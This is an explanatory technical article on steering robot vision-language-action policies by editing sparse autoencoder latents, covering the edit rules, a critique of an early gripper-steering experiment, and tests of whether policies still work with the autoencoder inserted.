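# Steering robot policies by editing sparse autoencoder latents at inference time

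## Robot policies built on language models, and what a sparse autoencoder does

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl" and, in many designs, the positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs movements. Roboticists also call it a policy, a general term for anything that maps a robot's observations to its next action. Engineers usually build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which is a language model that can also handle images, and training it further on recordings of robots under human remote control. Google established this approach in July 2023 with a model called RT-2. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Google's researchers told it to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, and it did. The model had learned to move objects from the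 robot recordings, which did not include Swift, and had learned to identify her from web data.

Engineers normally change how a vision-language-action model (VLA) behaves by training it further, which alters its weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training. Steering leaves the weights alone and alters the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes on the way from image to movement. Activations are hard to edit sensibly because they come as long vectors in which no single number has an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction in the set is called a latent, and people can name some of them, for instance "grasping an object".

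Since 2025, researchers have tried turning latents up or down while a robot works, to see whether editing a few of them can change what the robot does on demand and without side effects. The chosen behaviour, such as opening the gripper or reaching for the mug instead of the plate, should appear when the edit is on and stop when it is off, while the rest of the robot's competence stays intact. For example, an edit that opens the gripper should not also drive the arm into the table.

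### One control step

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters introduced in *OpenVLA* (2024), is the easiest to follow from end to end. At each step it receives one colour image and the instruction, with no record of earlier images (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). Two vision networks each turn the image into 256 patch descriptions (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). The model joins the two descriptions of each patch, and a small network called a projector converts the result into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. The instruction becomes a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. An ordinary language model, Llama 2, then processes the image and instruction vectors as a single sequence.

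Llama 2 is a transformer, a stack of layers that all work on the same running vectors. At each token position there is one such vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + u_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, and $u_\ell$ is the layer's update, which depends on the stream at this position and, through attention, on the streams at other positions. In OpenVLA the stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The stream is a convenient place for an edit because layers add to it rather than overwrite it, so a vector that a researcher adds at one layer stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

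After its last layer, OpenVLA outputs an action as seven tokens, one for each dimension of the movement: three for the displacement of the gripper, three for its rotation, and one for how far it opens. The range of each dimension is divided into 256 equal bins, running from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data so that outliers don't widen the bins. If a dimension runs from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide. OpenVLA reuses the 256 least used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary as bin numbers, and it is trained like an ordinary language model, to predict the next token. The robot carries out the action, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card.

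π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, ends differently. Its backbone, the part that comes from a vision-language model, is PaliGemma. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe how the backbone takes in several camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions as text tokens. The motion itself comes from a separate, smaller transformer called the action expert, and the link between the two networks is attention. At each layer, each position in the backbone computes a key and a value. A position in the action expert computes a query, and the match between query and key sets how much of the value flows across. The backbone's keys and values do not change while the action expert works, so the model can compute them once and store them, a saving that Black, Brown and colleagues described in *π0* (2024), the paper on the model's predecessor.

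The action expert generates movement by flow matching. In training, it receives recorded actions mixed with random noise and learns which way to shift the mixture to recover the recorded actions. At run time, it starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it has learned to produce a usable movement.

π0.5 outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 50 actions with continuous values rather than bins. It sends 50 commands a second, so a full chunk covers about one second of motion. The ten passes through the expert take time, which *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tries to reduce by starting from the actions the robot has just carried out, whereas π0.5 starts from noise.

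Editing activations has different effects in the two designs. OpenVLA picks the highest-scoring bin for each of its seven tokens, so an edit that raises the score of a neighbouring bin has no effect until that bin scores highest, and then the command jumps. The model also writes its tokens in order, so changing an early token can alter the ones after it. π0.5 has two residual streams, 2,048 numbers wide in the backbone and 1,024 in the action expert. An edit in the backbone can reach the arm only through the stored keys and values. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, left out the backbone's last layer because the model discards that layer's output after storing the keys and values, so an edit there would change nothing. An edit that stays on in the action expert is applied ten times for every chunk.

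Neither model carries information from one step to the next. Understanding AI notes that π0.5 starts with a fresh context each time it chooses an action, and OpenVLA has only a single image. An edit at one step therefore affects later steps only through the physical scene, because the arm has moved and the next image is different. To sustain a behaviour, the researcher has to keep applying the edit.

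Most other VLAs are variations on these two designs. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) surveys recent models and finds that most have backbones of 2 to 4 billion parameters and an output stage that either emits discrete tokens or uses flow matching or the closely related diffusion. Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7, from April 2026, also generates images of what the cameras should show after the next subtask, and some of the company's recent models keep a written summary of what the robot has already done. SAE research still uses older models. Both Jin and colleagues and Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained their SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5.

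### Superposition

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to find one number in the activations that stands for a closed gripper and edit it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Individual numbers in the residual stream are even less promising to edit. One could rotate all the stream's vectors and undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and the model would behave identically with completely different numbers, so there is no reason to expect any one number to mean anything.

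In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation for the muddle. A network may represent more features (recognisable properties of its input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little, which they call superposition. To demonstrate this, they trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that each pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

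Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one feature is fully active, each of its two neighbours seems to be active at 0.31. The other two directions get a value of −0.81, which a network can remove by setting negative values to zero. A threshold can filter out the false readings of 0.31 if features are rarely active together, but if they are often active together, the false readings add up and become impossible to tell from real ones. There is far more room in thousands of dimensions than in two. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

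If this picture is right, it is more natural to edit directions than neurons, and the right directions are those that let us describe each activation with only a few of them. The picture comes from toy networks, though, and may be too simple for large ones. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single line. The position of a gripper in space might be such a feature.

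### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE searches for such directions automatically. Researchers run the policy many times, record the vectors in the residual stream at one layer, and train the SAE to reproduce them through a bottleneck. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

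$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The input $x$ is a vector from the stream, with $d$ numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a learned matrix, and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, leaves a code $z$ with one value per latent. The decoder is linear. Each latent $i$ owns a direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each weighted by its latent's activation value, plus a constant offset. Training minimises

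$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

in which the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the total activation of the latents, so that most of them end up at zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two aims.

The second term pushes all active values towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues removed it and used a different encoder, $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing $k$. The robot studies follow this design. Swann and colleagues allow 100 active latents for each vector in π0.5's backbone and 64 in its action expert. Jin and colleagues use a variant that averages 64 per vector over a batch, so that complicated moments can use more latents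 than simple ones.

The loss rewards a compact description of the activations and has no term for meaning or behaviour, so only experiments can show whether the latents match anything a person would recognise or anything that moves the arm in a sensible way. The description always leaves a remainder, $x - \hat{x}$, which some rules for editing latents keep and others discard. When Gao and colleagues discarded it at one layer of GPT-4, by replacing the activations with the output of an SAE that had 16 million latents, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

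Another problem is dead latents, which stop activating at some point in training and never activate again. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. Their main remedies were to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and to add a second loss that trains the dead latents to predict the SAE's reconstruction error. In their largest SAE, only 7% of latents were dead.

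Dead latents are a worse problem on robot data. The argument from superposition calls for more directions than dimensions, yet both robot teams gave their SAEs for π0.5 exactly as many latents as the stream has dimensions. Swann and colleagues did so because larger dictionaries had far more dead latents and were no easier to interpret. For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues trained a dictionary eight times the width of the stream, with 32,768 latents. At the three deeper layers they examined, only 3% to 8% of those latents ever fired, which leaves roughly 1,000 to 2,600 live latents for a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Perhaps robot demonstrations contain fewer features than web text because they repeat a few dozen chores. Or perhaps these dictionaries combine things that the policy represents separately, in which case turning up one latent would turn up several behaviours at once.

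The technique comes from work on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) applied SAEs to the residual streams of two small models. Bricken and colleagues applied them to a one-layer model that October. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million latents. One of these latents represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic used it to steer the model.

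Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether sparse directions are easier to interpret. They showed a language model passages on which a latent fired, asked it to describe the latent, and then had it predict from the description alone where else the latent would fire. The latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, SAE latents scored well above neurons, random directions and directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank with depth and had nearly gone by the last layer. Scores also varied between latents. Among the first five in one dictionary, a latent for the letter W scored 0.55, while one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so its description did not help predict when it fired. With a robot, there is no text to describe, so researchers have to match a latent's activity to video or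 to events in the arm's motion, which takes more work and leaves more room for error.

### Rollouts and benchmarks

Researchers need closed-loop rollouts, which are full attempts at a task from start to finish, to tell whether an edit changes what a robot ends up doing. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of rollouts that complete the task. The simplest check of an edit is to see whether it changes the action the policy predicts from a recorded image, but this misses later effects, because each movement changes the next image. Small errors can compound. If each of 100 steps carried a 1% chance of an unrecoverable slip, only 37% of attempts would succeed. The policy may also correct an error, such as a gripper slightly to the left of the cup.

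An experiment in *OpenVLA* suggests how much results on recorded data and on a real robot can differ. The developers stored the model's weights at lower precision to save memory. On recorded data, the 8-bit version predicted action tokens about as accurately as the original, but on a real arm its success rate was 58.1%, against 71.3% for the original. The developers attribute the drop to speed, because the 8-bit version ran at 1.2 steps a second on their hardware and the robot's training data was recorded at five. A 4-bit version, which ran faster, succeeded 71.9% of the time. Each figure rests on 80 rollouts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 13-point drop is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Many steering results rest on samples of about this size or smaller, so differences of a few points between two conditions mean little.

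Rollouts on real robots are slow, so most experiments use simulation. LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated household manipulation tasks for a single arm, with four suites that vary the layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. SimplerEnv simulates real test setups so that researchers can test policies trained on real-robot data without the robot. DROID is a large training dataset of demonstrations that people recorded with a real Franka arm in many places. Its variety made it hard for OpenVLA to fit, so the developers dropped it for the last third of training.

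High scores on LIBERO should be treated with some caution. Swann and colleagues point to LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark with systematically changed scenes, on which policies' success rates fell from more than 90% to nearly zero. Such a policy may be replaying movements it memorised for a familiar scene, and a latent that steers it there may have no effect in other scenes.

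## How a latent is edited, and the first test on a robot gripper

To steer a robot with an SAE, a researcher changes the policy's activation vector at one layer and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The SAE's encoder first computes a list of latent values, called the code, from that vector. The researcher then gives a latent a new value and uses it to produce a new vector in the residual stream. Robot researchers have used three rules for this last step, and the same latent can have quite different effects depending on the rule.

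### Three edit rules

In a replacement edit, the SAE sits directly in the path of the computation. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code, the researcher adds a vector $v$ with one entry per latent, multiplied by a steering strength $\alpha$, and the decoder's output overwrites the activation:

$$x' = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(x) + \alpha v\big)$$

To turn up a single latent, the researcher sets $v$ to 1 in that latent's position and 0 everywhere else. The later layers receive only the decoder's output, so even at $\alpha = 0$, anything the SAE failed to capture is lost.

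Direct addition does without the encoder. The researcher takes the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ and adds a multiple of it to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Swann and colleagues steer this way, adding the same vector at every token position and at each of the small steps by which π0.5 turns noise into a movement. Their decoder directions all have length 1, so $\alpha$ is the length of the shift. Whether a given $\alpha$ is large depends on how long the stream's vectors are at that layer.

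Scaling multiplies the value a latent already has. Jin and colleagues encode the activation, multiply the values of a chosen set $S$ of latents by $\alpha$ to get a new code $z'$, decode the old and new codes, and add only the difference to the stream:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z) = x + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i$$

With this rule, $\alpha = 1$ means no edit, $\alpha = 0$ removes the latents' contribution and $\alpha = 2$ doubles it. In the other two rules, $\alpha = 0$ means no edit, so strengths can't be compared directly between papers that use different rules. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes much the same idea for an image model, which is to amplify the latents that are active for a picture and decode the change.

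Jin and colleagues' edit is residual-preserving: it adds only a difference, so the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct stays in the stream. Direct addition also keeps that part because it removes nothing.

For example, suppose the stream has three dimensions and the SAE has two latents, with decoder directions $d_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $d_2 = (0,1,0)$ and no constant offset. The current activation is $x = (2, 1, 0.5)$, and the encoder gives the latents the values 1.8 and 0.9. The reconstruction is then $\hat{x} = (1.8, 0.9, 0)$, and the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is $(0.2, 0.1, 0.5)$.

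Adding 2 to the second latent raises it to 2.9, and replacement puts $(1.8, 2.9, 0)$ into the stream. The residual-preserving form adds only the change in the decoder's output, $(0, 2, 0)$, to the original activation, which gives $(2, 3, 0.5)$. The two results differ by $(0.2, 0.1, 0.5)$, which is exactly the reconstruction error. Most of the error is in the third dimension, where neither latent points, so replacement sets that number to zero. The error is only about 6% of the activation by squared length (0.30 out of 5.25), which would look fine in a training log. But if the later layers read the gripper command from the third number, replacement erases the command.

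The table also includes a second moment from the same imaginary run, when the activation is $(2, 0, 0.5)$ and the second latent is off.

| Edit to the second latent | Latent at 0.9 | Latent at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, no SAE | (2, 1, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0.5) |
| Replacement, adding 0 | (1.8, 0.9, 0) | (1.8, 0, 0) |
| Replacement, adding 2 | (1.8, 2.9, 0) | (1.8, 2, 0) |
| Direct addition of $2d_2$ | (2, 3, 0.5) | (2, 2, 0.5) |
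| Scaling with $\alpha = 2$ | (2, 1.9, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0.5) |

Scaling has no effect at the second moment, whatever the value of $\alpha$, because the latent is zero. Most latents in a real SAE are zero most of the time. In the SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained on π0.5's backbone, about 64 of 2,048 latents are active for each vector, so the average latent is zero for about 97% of vectors. Direct addition has an effect even when the latent is zero, which makes it better for starting a behaviour but also more likely to push the stream into a state the policy never encountered in training.

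### What the autoencoder contributes

The decoder is linear, and this has a slightly deflating consequence. Adding a fixed vector $\alpha v$ to the code changes the decoder's output by

$$\mathrm{Dec}(z + \alpha v) - \mathrm{Dec}(z) = \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}\, v$$

Neither $x$ nor $z$ appears on the right-hand side, so the shift is the same for every image and every instruction. A researcher could compute $W_{\text{dec}}v$ once, delete the SAE and add the resulting vector to the stream, and the policy would behave just as it does under the residual-preserving edit. The vector is dense, meaning that most of its thousands of entries are not zero, and it is the same sort of object as the steering vectors that people find without any SAE. For a single latent it is simply $d_i$. Replacement adds this dense vector too, but also subtracts the reconstruction error:

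$$x' = x + \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}\, v - (x - \hat{x})$$

Some implementation details break the equivalence. If the researcher subtracts from a latent and resets negative values to zero, as a ReLU encoder would, the size of the shift depends on how active the latent was. Swann and colleagues' SAE normalises each activation to length 1 before encoding it and restores the length afterwards, so adding one unit to a latent would move a long activation further than a short one. Their steering rule skips the normalisation and adds the same shift regardless of the activation's length.

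When the edit is a fixed addition, the SAE is used only before the robot moves. It supplies a list of candidate directions and a record of when each one is active, which people can compare with video. Without this list, the researcher has to find a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions some other way.

Scaling also needs the SAE at run time. At each step, the encoder measures how active the latent is, and the edit grows or shrinks accordingly. Scaling can strengthen or suppress something the policy is already computing, without a separate rule for when to apply the edit.

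A researcher who does not know which latents to choose can derive them from examples. Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025) did this with language models, using contrastive pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in one property and otherwise match as closely as possible. The encoder computes a code for both members of each pair, and the average difference over $N$ pairs gives a contrastive latent vector:

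$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(z(x_i^+) - z(x_i^-)\big)$$

Whatever the two members share tends to cancel, and latents that track the property of interest should remain. But the linear decoder limits what this can achieve. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error, and a bar for the average over pairs. Decoding $v$ then gives

$$W_{\text{dec}}\, v = \overline{(x^+ - x^-)} - \overline{(e^+ - e^-)}$$

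The first term is the difference of means, the ordinary steering vector computed by subtracting average activations without an SAE. The second is the part of that difference that the SAE does not reconstruct. A contrastive latent vector that keeps every latent is therefore the ordinary steering vector without that part. The missing part might be noise, in which case removing it helps a little. Any more dependable advantage has to come from inspecting the latents in $v$ and discarding some of them.

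### The gripper experiment

Khan, Boskov and colleagues (2025) were the first to steer a robot policy with an SAE, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (September 2025) had already steered VLAs without an SAE, using internal directions for qualities such as speed. Khan, Boskov and colleagues therefore go too far in describing their work as the first steering in the action space of such policies.

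The policy was a version of Magma, which combines an image network with the language model LLaMA-3-8B and can operate computer interfaces as well as robots. Khan and colleagues ran it in SimplerEnv on the task "put carrot on plate". They took an existing SAE for layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct from a public library instead of training their own. It is very probably the SAE described in Han's *Llama-3-8B SAEs (layer 25, Post-MLP Residual Stream)* (2024), which has 65,536 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The layer and model match, Khan and colleagues report latent numbers above 60,000, and Neuronpedia's catalogue page *Llama3-8B-IT* lists only one SAE for the model.

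They collected contrastive pairs of inputs with similar scenes and instructions, where the target action was "open gripper" in one input and "close gripper" in the other. For each input, they recorded the residual stream at the point where the policy selects its action. They then discarded latents that were rarely active or often active in both members of a pair, and averaged the differences in the remaining latents. While the robot worked, they applied the replacement rule only at the final action token, encoding the activation, adding $\alpha v$, decoding the result, and overwriting the original activation.

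The steered policy kept its gripper open for longer than the unsteered one. Khan and colleagues plot a ratio of gripper-open times, with one bar for each condition, but they don't give the size of the increase in the text. Latent 4909 stood out in the comparison of open and closed pairs. They report that amplifying its direction alone also had a significant effect on the gripper.

Khan and colleagues plot about twenty other latents that shift along with 4909, more weakly but persistently, and call this "inadvertent co-activation". They take it to mean that the directions are not fully separate, so steering one latent inevitably disturbs others. This is plausible, because adding $\alpha d_i$ to the stream changes the encoder's input to every other latent $j$ by $\alpha$ times the overlap between $d_i$ and latent $j$'s encoder weights, and with 65,536 latents in 4,096 dimensions there must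 be a lot of overlap. But the caption describes the latents as sorted by mean activation difference, which might be the difference between the open and closed inputs before any steering. In that case, the plot shows that many latents distinguish open from closed, and it is little evidence of how steering 4909 affects other latents.

The choice of SAE is a reason to doubt the main result. *Magma* (2025) reports that training on robot data, screenshots and video changed all the model's weights, including those of the language model. Han's SAE was trained on the original language model's activations on web pages, but Khan and colleagues applied it to the changed model, at a token that encodes robot motion. Its reconstructions there could be poor, and the replacement rule carries all of the error into the edited activation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody optimised the SAE for robot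 control and that their results are sensitive to how well it fits. They do not report a reconstruction-only control, in which the SAE's output replaces the activation with nothing added, so the gripper might have stayed open because of the reconstruction and not because of $v$. Jin and colleagues found that reconstructions can stop a policy from working even when the SAE was trained on that policy's own activations.

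They also don't report a control with a random direction. In a normal attempt at this task, the gripper is open while the arm approaches the carrot, closed while it carries the carrot and open again after the release. The gripper stays closed for long only if the grasp succeeds. An edit that spoils the grasp for any reason sends the arm back to try again with an open gripper, which increases the total open time. A single wrong command at a critical moment could have this effect, and a random vector of the same length might well produce one.

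They also leave out the number of trials and the success rate. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced SimplerEnv, uses 24 trials for the standard version of the task. The carrot lies on one corner of a 15-centimetre square and the plate on another, which gives 12 arrangements, each with two orientations of the carrot. Magma's average success rate on the four tasks of this group is 35.4%, so even the unsteered policy probably fails often, and its failures would add a lot of noise to any measure of open time. Khan and colleagues write in the abstract that steering preserved the policy's "overall coherence", but they give no measurement of it. They also say that they varied $\alpha$ to look for side effects, but present no results.

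The location of the edit may have limited the harm. The paper's diagram of an action lists the hand's displacement and rotation before the gripper, so the final action token probably controls the gripper. If so, the edit comes too late to change the arm's movement in that step and can affect later movement only through the next image. A generally broken policy would then be a less likely explanation for the result, but a poor reconstruction that happens to decode as "open" would still be possible.

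Khan and colleagues also describe the contrastive pairs inconsistently, in one place as inputs that differ only in the target action and in another as scenes that differ only in the state of the gripper. The difference matters because just before a grasp the gripper is open and the right action is to close it, so a direction that represents "the gripper looks open" could make the policy more likely to close it. The reported effect goes the other way, which is some evidence that the vector has to do with the command. It would help to know when latent 4909 is active, in text or during robot runs, but Khan and colleagues do not say. Swann and colleagues criticise this omission. They also object that the contrastive edit moves many latents at once, so one cannot credit the effect to any single interpretable latent.

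Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the study is narrow, covering one binary behaviour in simulation. The method has no practical use for opening a gripper, because the gripper command is one of the policy's outputs and a programmer can overwrite it directly. The experiment matters as a test of principle, because it suggests that an SAE direction can influence what a robot does, even when the SAE was trained only on text. It does not establish that the SAE was responsible for the influence or that the influence is reliable.

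### Four meanings of "discrete behaviour"

Khan and colleagues describe steering "discrete robot actions", a phrase that can mean at least four things. These meanings are easy to distinguish in the carrot task.

The narrowest meaning is a change in an action token, which happens when an edit makes OpenVLA choose a different bin for a dimension of movement. This is easy to measure, even on a single recorded image, but the change in movement may be trivial because neighbouring bins are so close together. This meaning does not apply to the movements π0.5 generates at run time, because they are continuous values.

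A gripper event is the physical opening or closing of the fingers. It usually takes more than one command, because the fingers need time to move and the policy may reverse the command at the next step in response to a new observation. Khan and colleagues measured something close to this by recording how long the gripper stayed open. But total open time doesn't distinguish one long opening from several short ones, or an opening above the plate from one that drops the carrot on the floor.

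Another possible target for an edit is the object the arm reaches for, such as the carrot or a spoon. The choice of object is discrete but the movement toward it is continuous, so the edit has to influence a long series of commands consistently. The carrot task cannot test this because the carrot is the only object to pick up. SimplerEnv's "move {obj1} near {obj2}" task can, because it has three objects on the table, one of which is a distractor.

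Finally, a discrete behaviour can be a task outcome, such as whether the carrot is on the plate at the end of the rollout. The task succeeds only if every stage goes right, so almost any sufficiently large disturbance will lower the success rate. An edit that lowers it is therefore very weak evidence of control. Raising the success rate, or moving success from one task to another, is much harder.

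Success at one of these levels does not guarantee success at the next. *ViPRA* (2025), which evaluates policies on the same group of SimplerEnv tasks, reports a grasp rate alongside the success rate because a robot may pick up the carrot and then fail to put it down properly. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) scores object choice, grasp and completed task separately when redirecting a robot between objects. In 60 trials, SAE edits made the arm go for the intended object 88% of the time and complete the task with it 75% of the time, so quoting either figure alone as the success rate of steering would be misleading.

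### Tests for reliable control

A bar that goes up when the edit is on is a reasonable start, but relying on the edit would require knowing more. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes earlier attempts to steer VLAs as often having "inconsistent, off-target, or weak effects", and each of these problems can be measured.

The most basic measurement is the hit rate, the share of rollouts in which the intended behaviour occurs while the edit is on. The researcher needs to define the behaviour beforehand, for example as "the gripper opens within one second", and measure how often it occurs without the edit. If the gripper opens in half the rollouts without the edit, a hit rate of 60% is a poor result. The researcher also needs enough rollouts. With 20 hits in 24 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 93%, which is too wide a range to judge how reliable the edit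 is.

Side effects are everything else that changes. For a gripper edit, one would check whether the arm still follows roughly the same path, whether it hits anything and whether the robot can still do tasks that the edit should not affect. Hit rate alone is not enough, because one can always increase it by raising $\alpha$ until the policy does nothing but open its gripper. Researchers should therefore report hit rates and side effects at the same value of $\alpha$, ideally over a range of values, so that readers can see whether any are strong enough to work without making the policy unusable.

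A transfer test checks whether the edit works in scenes that were not used to choose it. A researcher who tries dozens of latents at several strengths on one scene will probably find a combination that seems to work there by luck. The edit may also rely on something peculiar to that scene, which is a serious possibility for policies whose success depends on familiar layouts. The remedy is to choose the latents and the strength on one set of scenes and test them unchanged on another, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* does. For the carrot task, a researcher could choose the edit on six of the 12 arrangements of carrot and plate and test it on the other six. A more demanding test would use a different object and room.

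The last test is a comparison with random edits, which can be done in two ways. The first is to edit latents chosen at random from those that are sometimes active, as Jin and colleagues do. If these work as well as the chosen latent, the reasons for choosing it were worthless, even if its label sounds sensible. The second is to add a random dense vector of the same length as the edit, which shows whether the SAE's directions are any better than arbitrary ones. The lengths have to match because a longer vector generally disturbs the policy more. With a replacement edit, the researcher should also pass the activation through the SAE before adding the random vector, so that both edits include the reconstruction error.

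## Whether the policy still works when the autoencoder is inserted

A replacement edit runs the policy on the SAE's reconstructions, so it can only work if the policy can work from them. Reconstruction accuracy measures how close the decoded vector $\hat{x}$ is to the original activation $x$ on recorded data. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

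Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Some papers report the normalised error instead, which is roughly 1 minus this score.

The reconstruction-only test measures behavioural fidelity, meaning what the robot does when the autoencoder is inserted. The researcher overwrites the activations at one layer with unedited reconstructions throughout closed-loop rollouts and compares the success rate with the policy's normal one. Many SAEs with excellent reconstruction accuracy fail this test on robot policies.

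### OpenVLA fails and π0.5 does not

Jin and colleagues ran the test on the 40 tasks of LIBERO's four suites. They trained a separate SAE for each suite and layer and ran ten rollouts per task, or 400 for each layer in the table.

| Network | Layer | Variance explained | Success without SAE | Success on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
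| OpenVLA | 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0 | 0.982 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 backbone | 5 | 0.987 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 backbone | 11 | 0.963 | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 16 | 0.996 | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0 | 0.997 | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 action expert | 5 | 0.997 | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 11 | 0.984 | 96.4% | 95.8% |
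| π0.5 action expert | 17 | 0.959 | 96.4% | 97.2% |

OpenVLA never succeeded with the SAE inserted at layer 16, although that SAE was the most accurate in the table. With an SAE at layer 31, the last layer, it kept about half of its normal success rate, but success varied widely by suite. It succeeded 67% of the time on the Spatial suite and 38% on the Goal suite, which implies an average of about 17% on the other two. An unlucky training run is unlikely to explain the drop. On the Goal suite, Jin and colleagues trained SAEs for layer 31 from three random starting points, and the policy's success rate with these averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, compared with 76% for the unmodified policy from the same starting scenes.

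π0.5 lost at most a point, which is within the noise. Its tolerance is even more striking than the table suggests, because the backbone's accuracy scores include padding. The model has input slots for a third camera that LIBERO lacks and for text longer than the actual instruction. When Jin and colleagues counted only the positions that the policy attends to, variance explained ranged from 0.852 to 0.995 across the four backbone layers. So π0.5 worked normally at a layer where the SAE missed about 15% of the variance, and OpenVLA failed completely at one where it missed 0.1%. In terms of length, the typical error was about 38% of an activation's typical distance from the average in the first case and about 3% in the second.

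Another of their checks suggests that OpenVLA's SAEs lose information related to success. They averaged the activations over each rollout and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the rollout had succeeded. On the Spatial suite, the classifier was right 97.6% of the time with the original activations and 79.4% with the SAE's latent values (guessing gives 50%). The gap on the other suites was 2 to 10 percentage points.

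### From a small error to a stalled arm

Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to OpenVLA's action tokens. A small error at an early layer can grow through later layers until a different bin scores highest. The wrong token can then cause errors in the tokens after it, and the wrong movement changes the next camera image.

The failed rollouts usually ended with the policy issuing commands close to zero. The arm then stays where it is, so the next image is the same as the last one. OpenVLA has no memory of earlier images and always picks the top-scoring bin, so it issues the same command again and the arm stays stuck. π0.5 may be less prone to this because it starts each chunk from fresh random noise, so the same image need not lead to exactly the same movement.

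This account also fits the partial success at layer 31. No later layers can amplify the error there, so it can only change which token the policy chooses, and it can affect later tokens only through that choice.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found the same pattern in OpenVLA. Their SAEs explained 87% to 96% of the variance, but with an SAE inserted, success was 0% at every layer except the last. They then switched to OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version that has the same 7-billion-parameter language model but outputs actions as continuous numbers instead of bins. They report 99.2% success with an SAE inserted in this version, and conclude that the form of the actions determines whether an SAE can be used.

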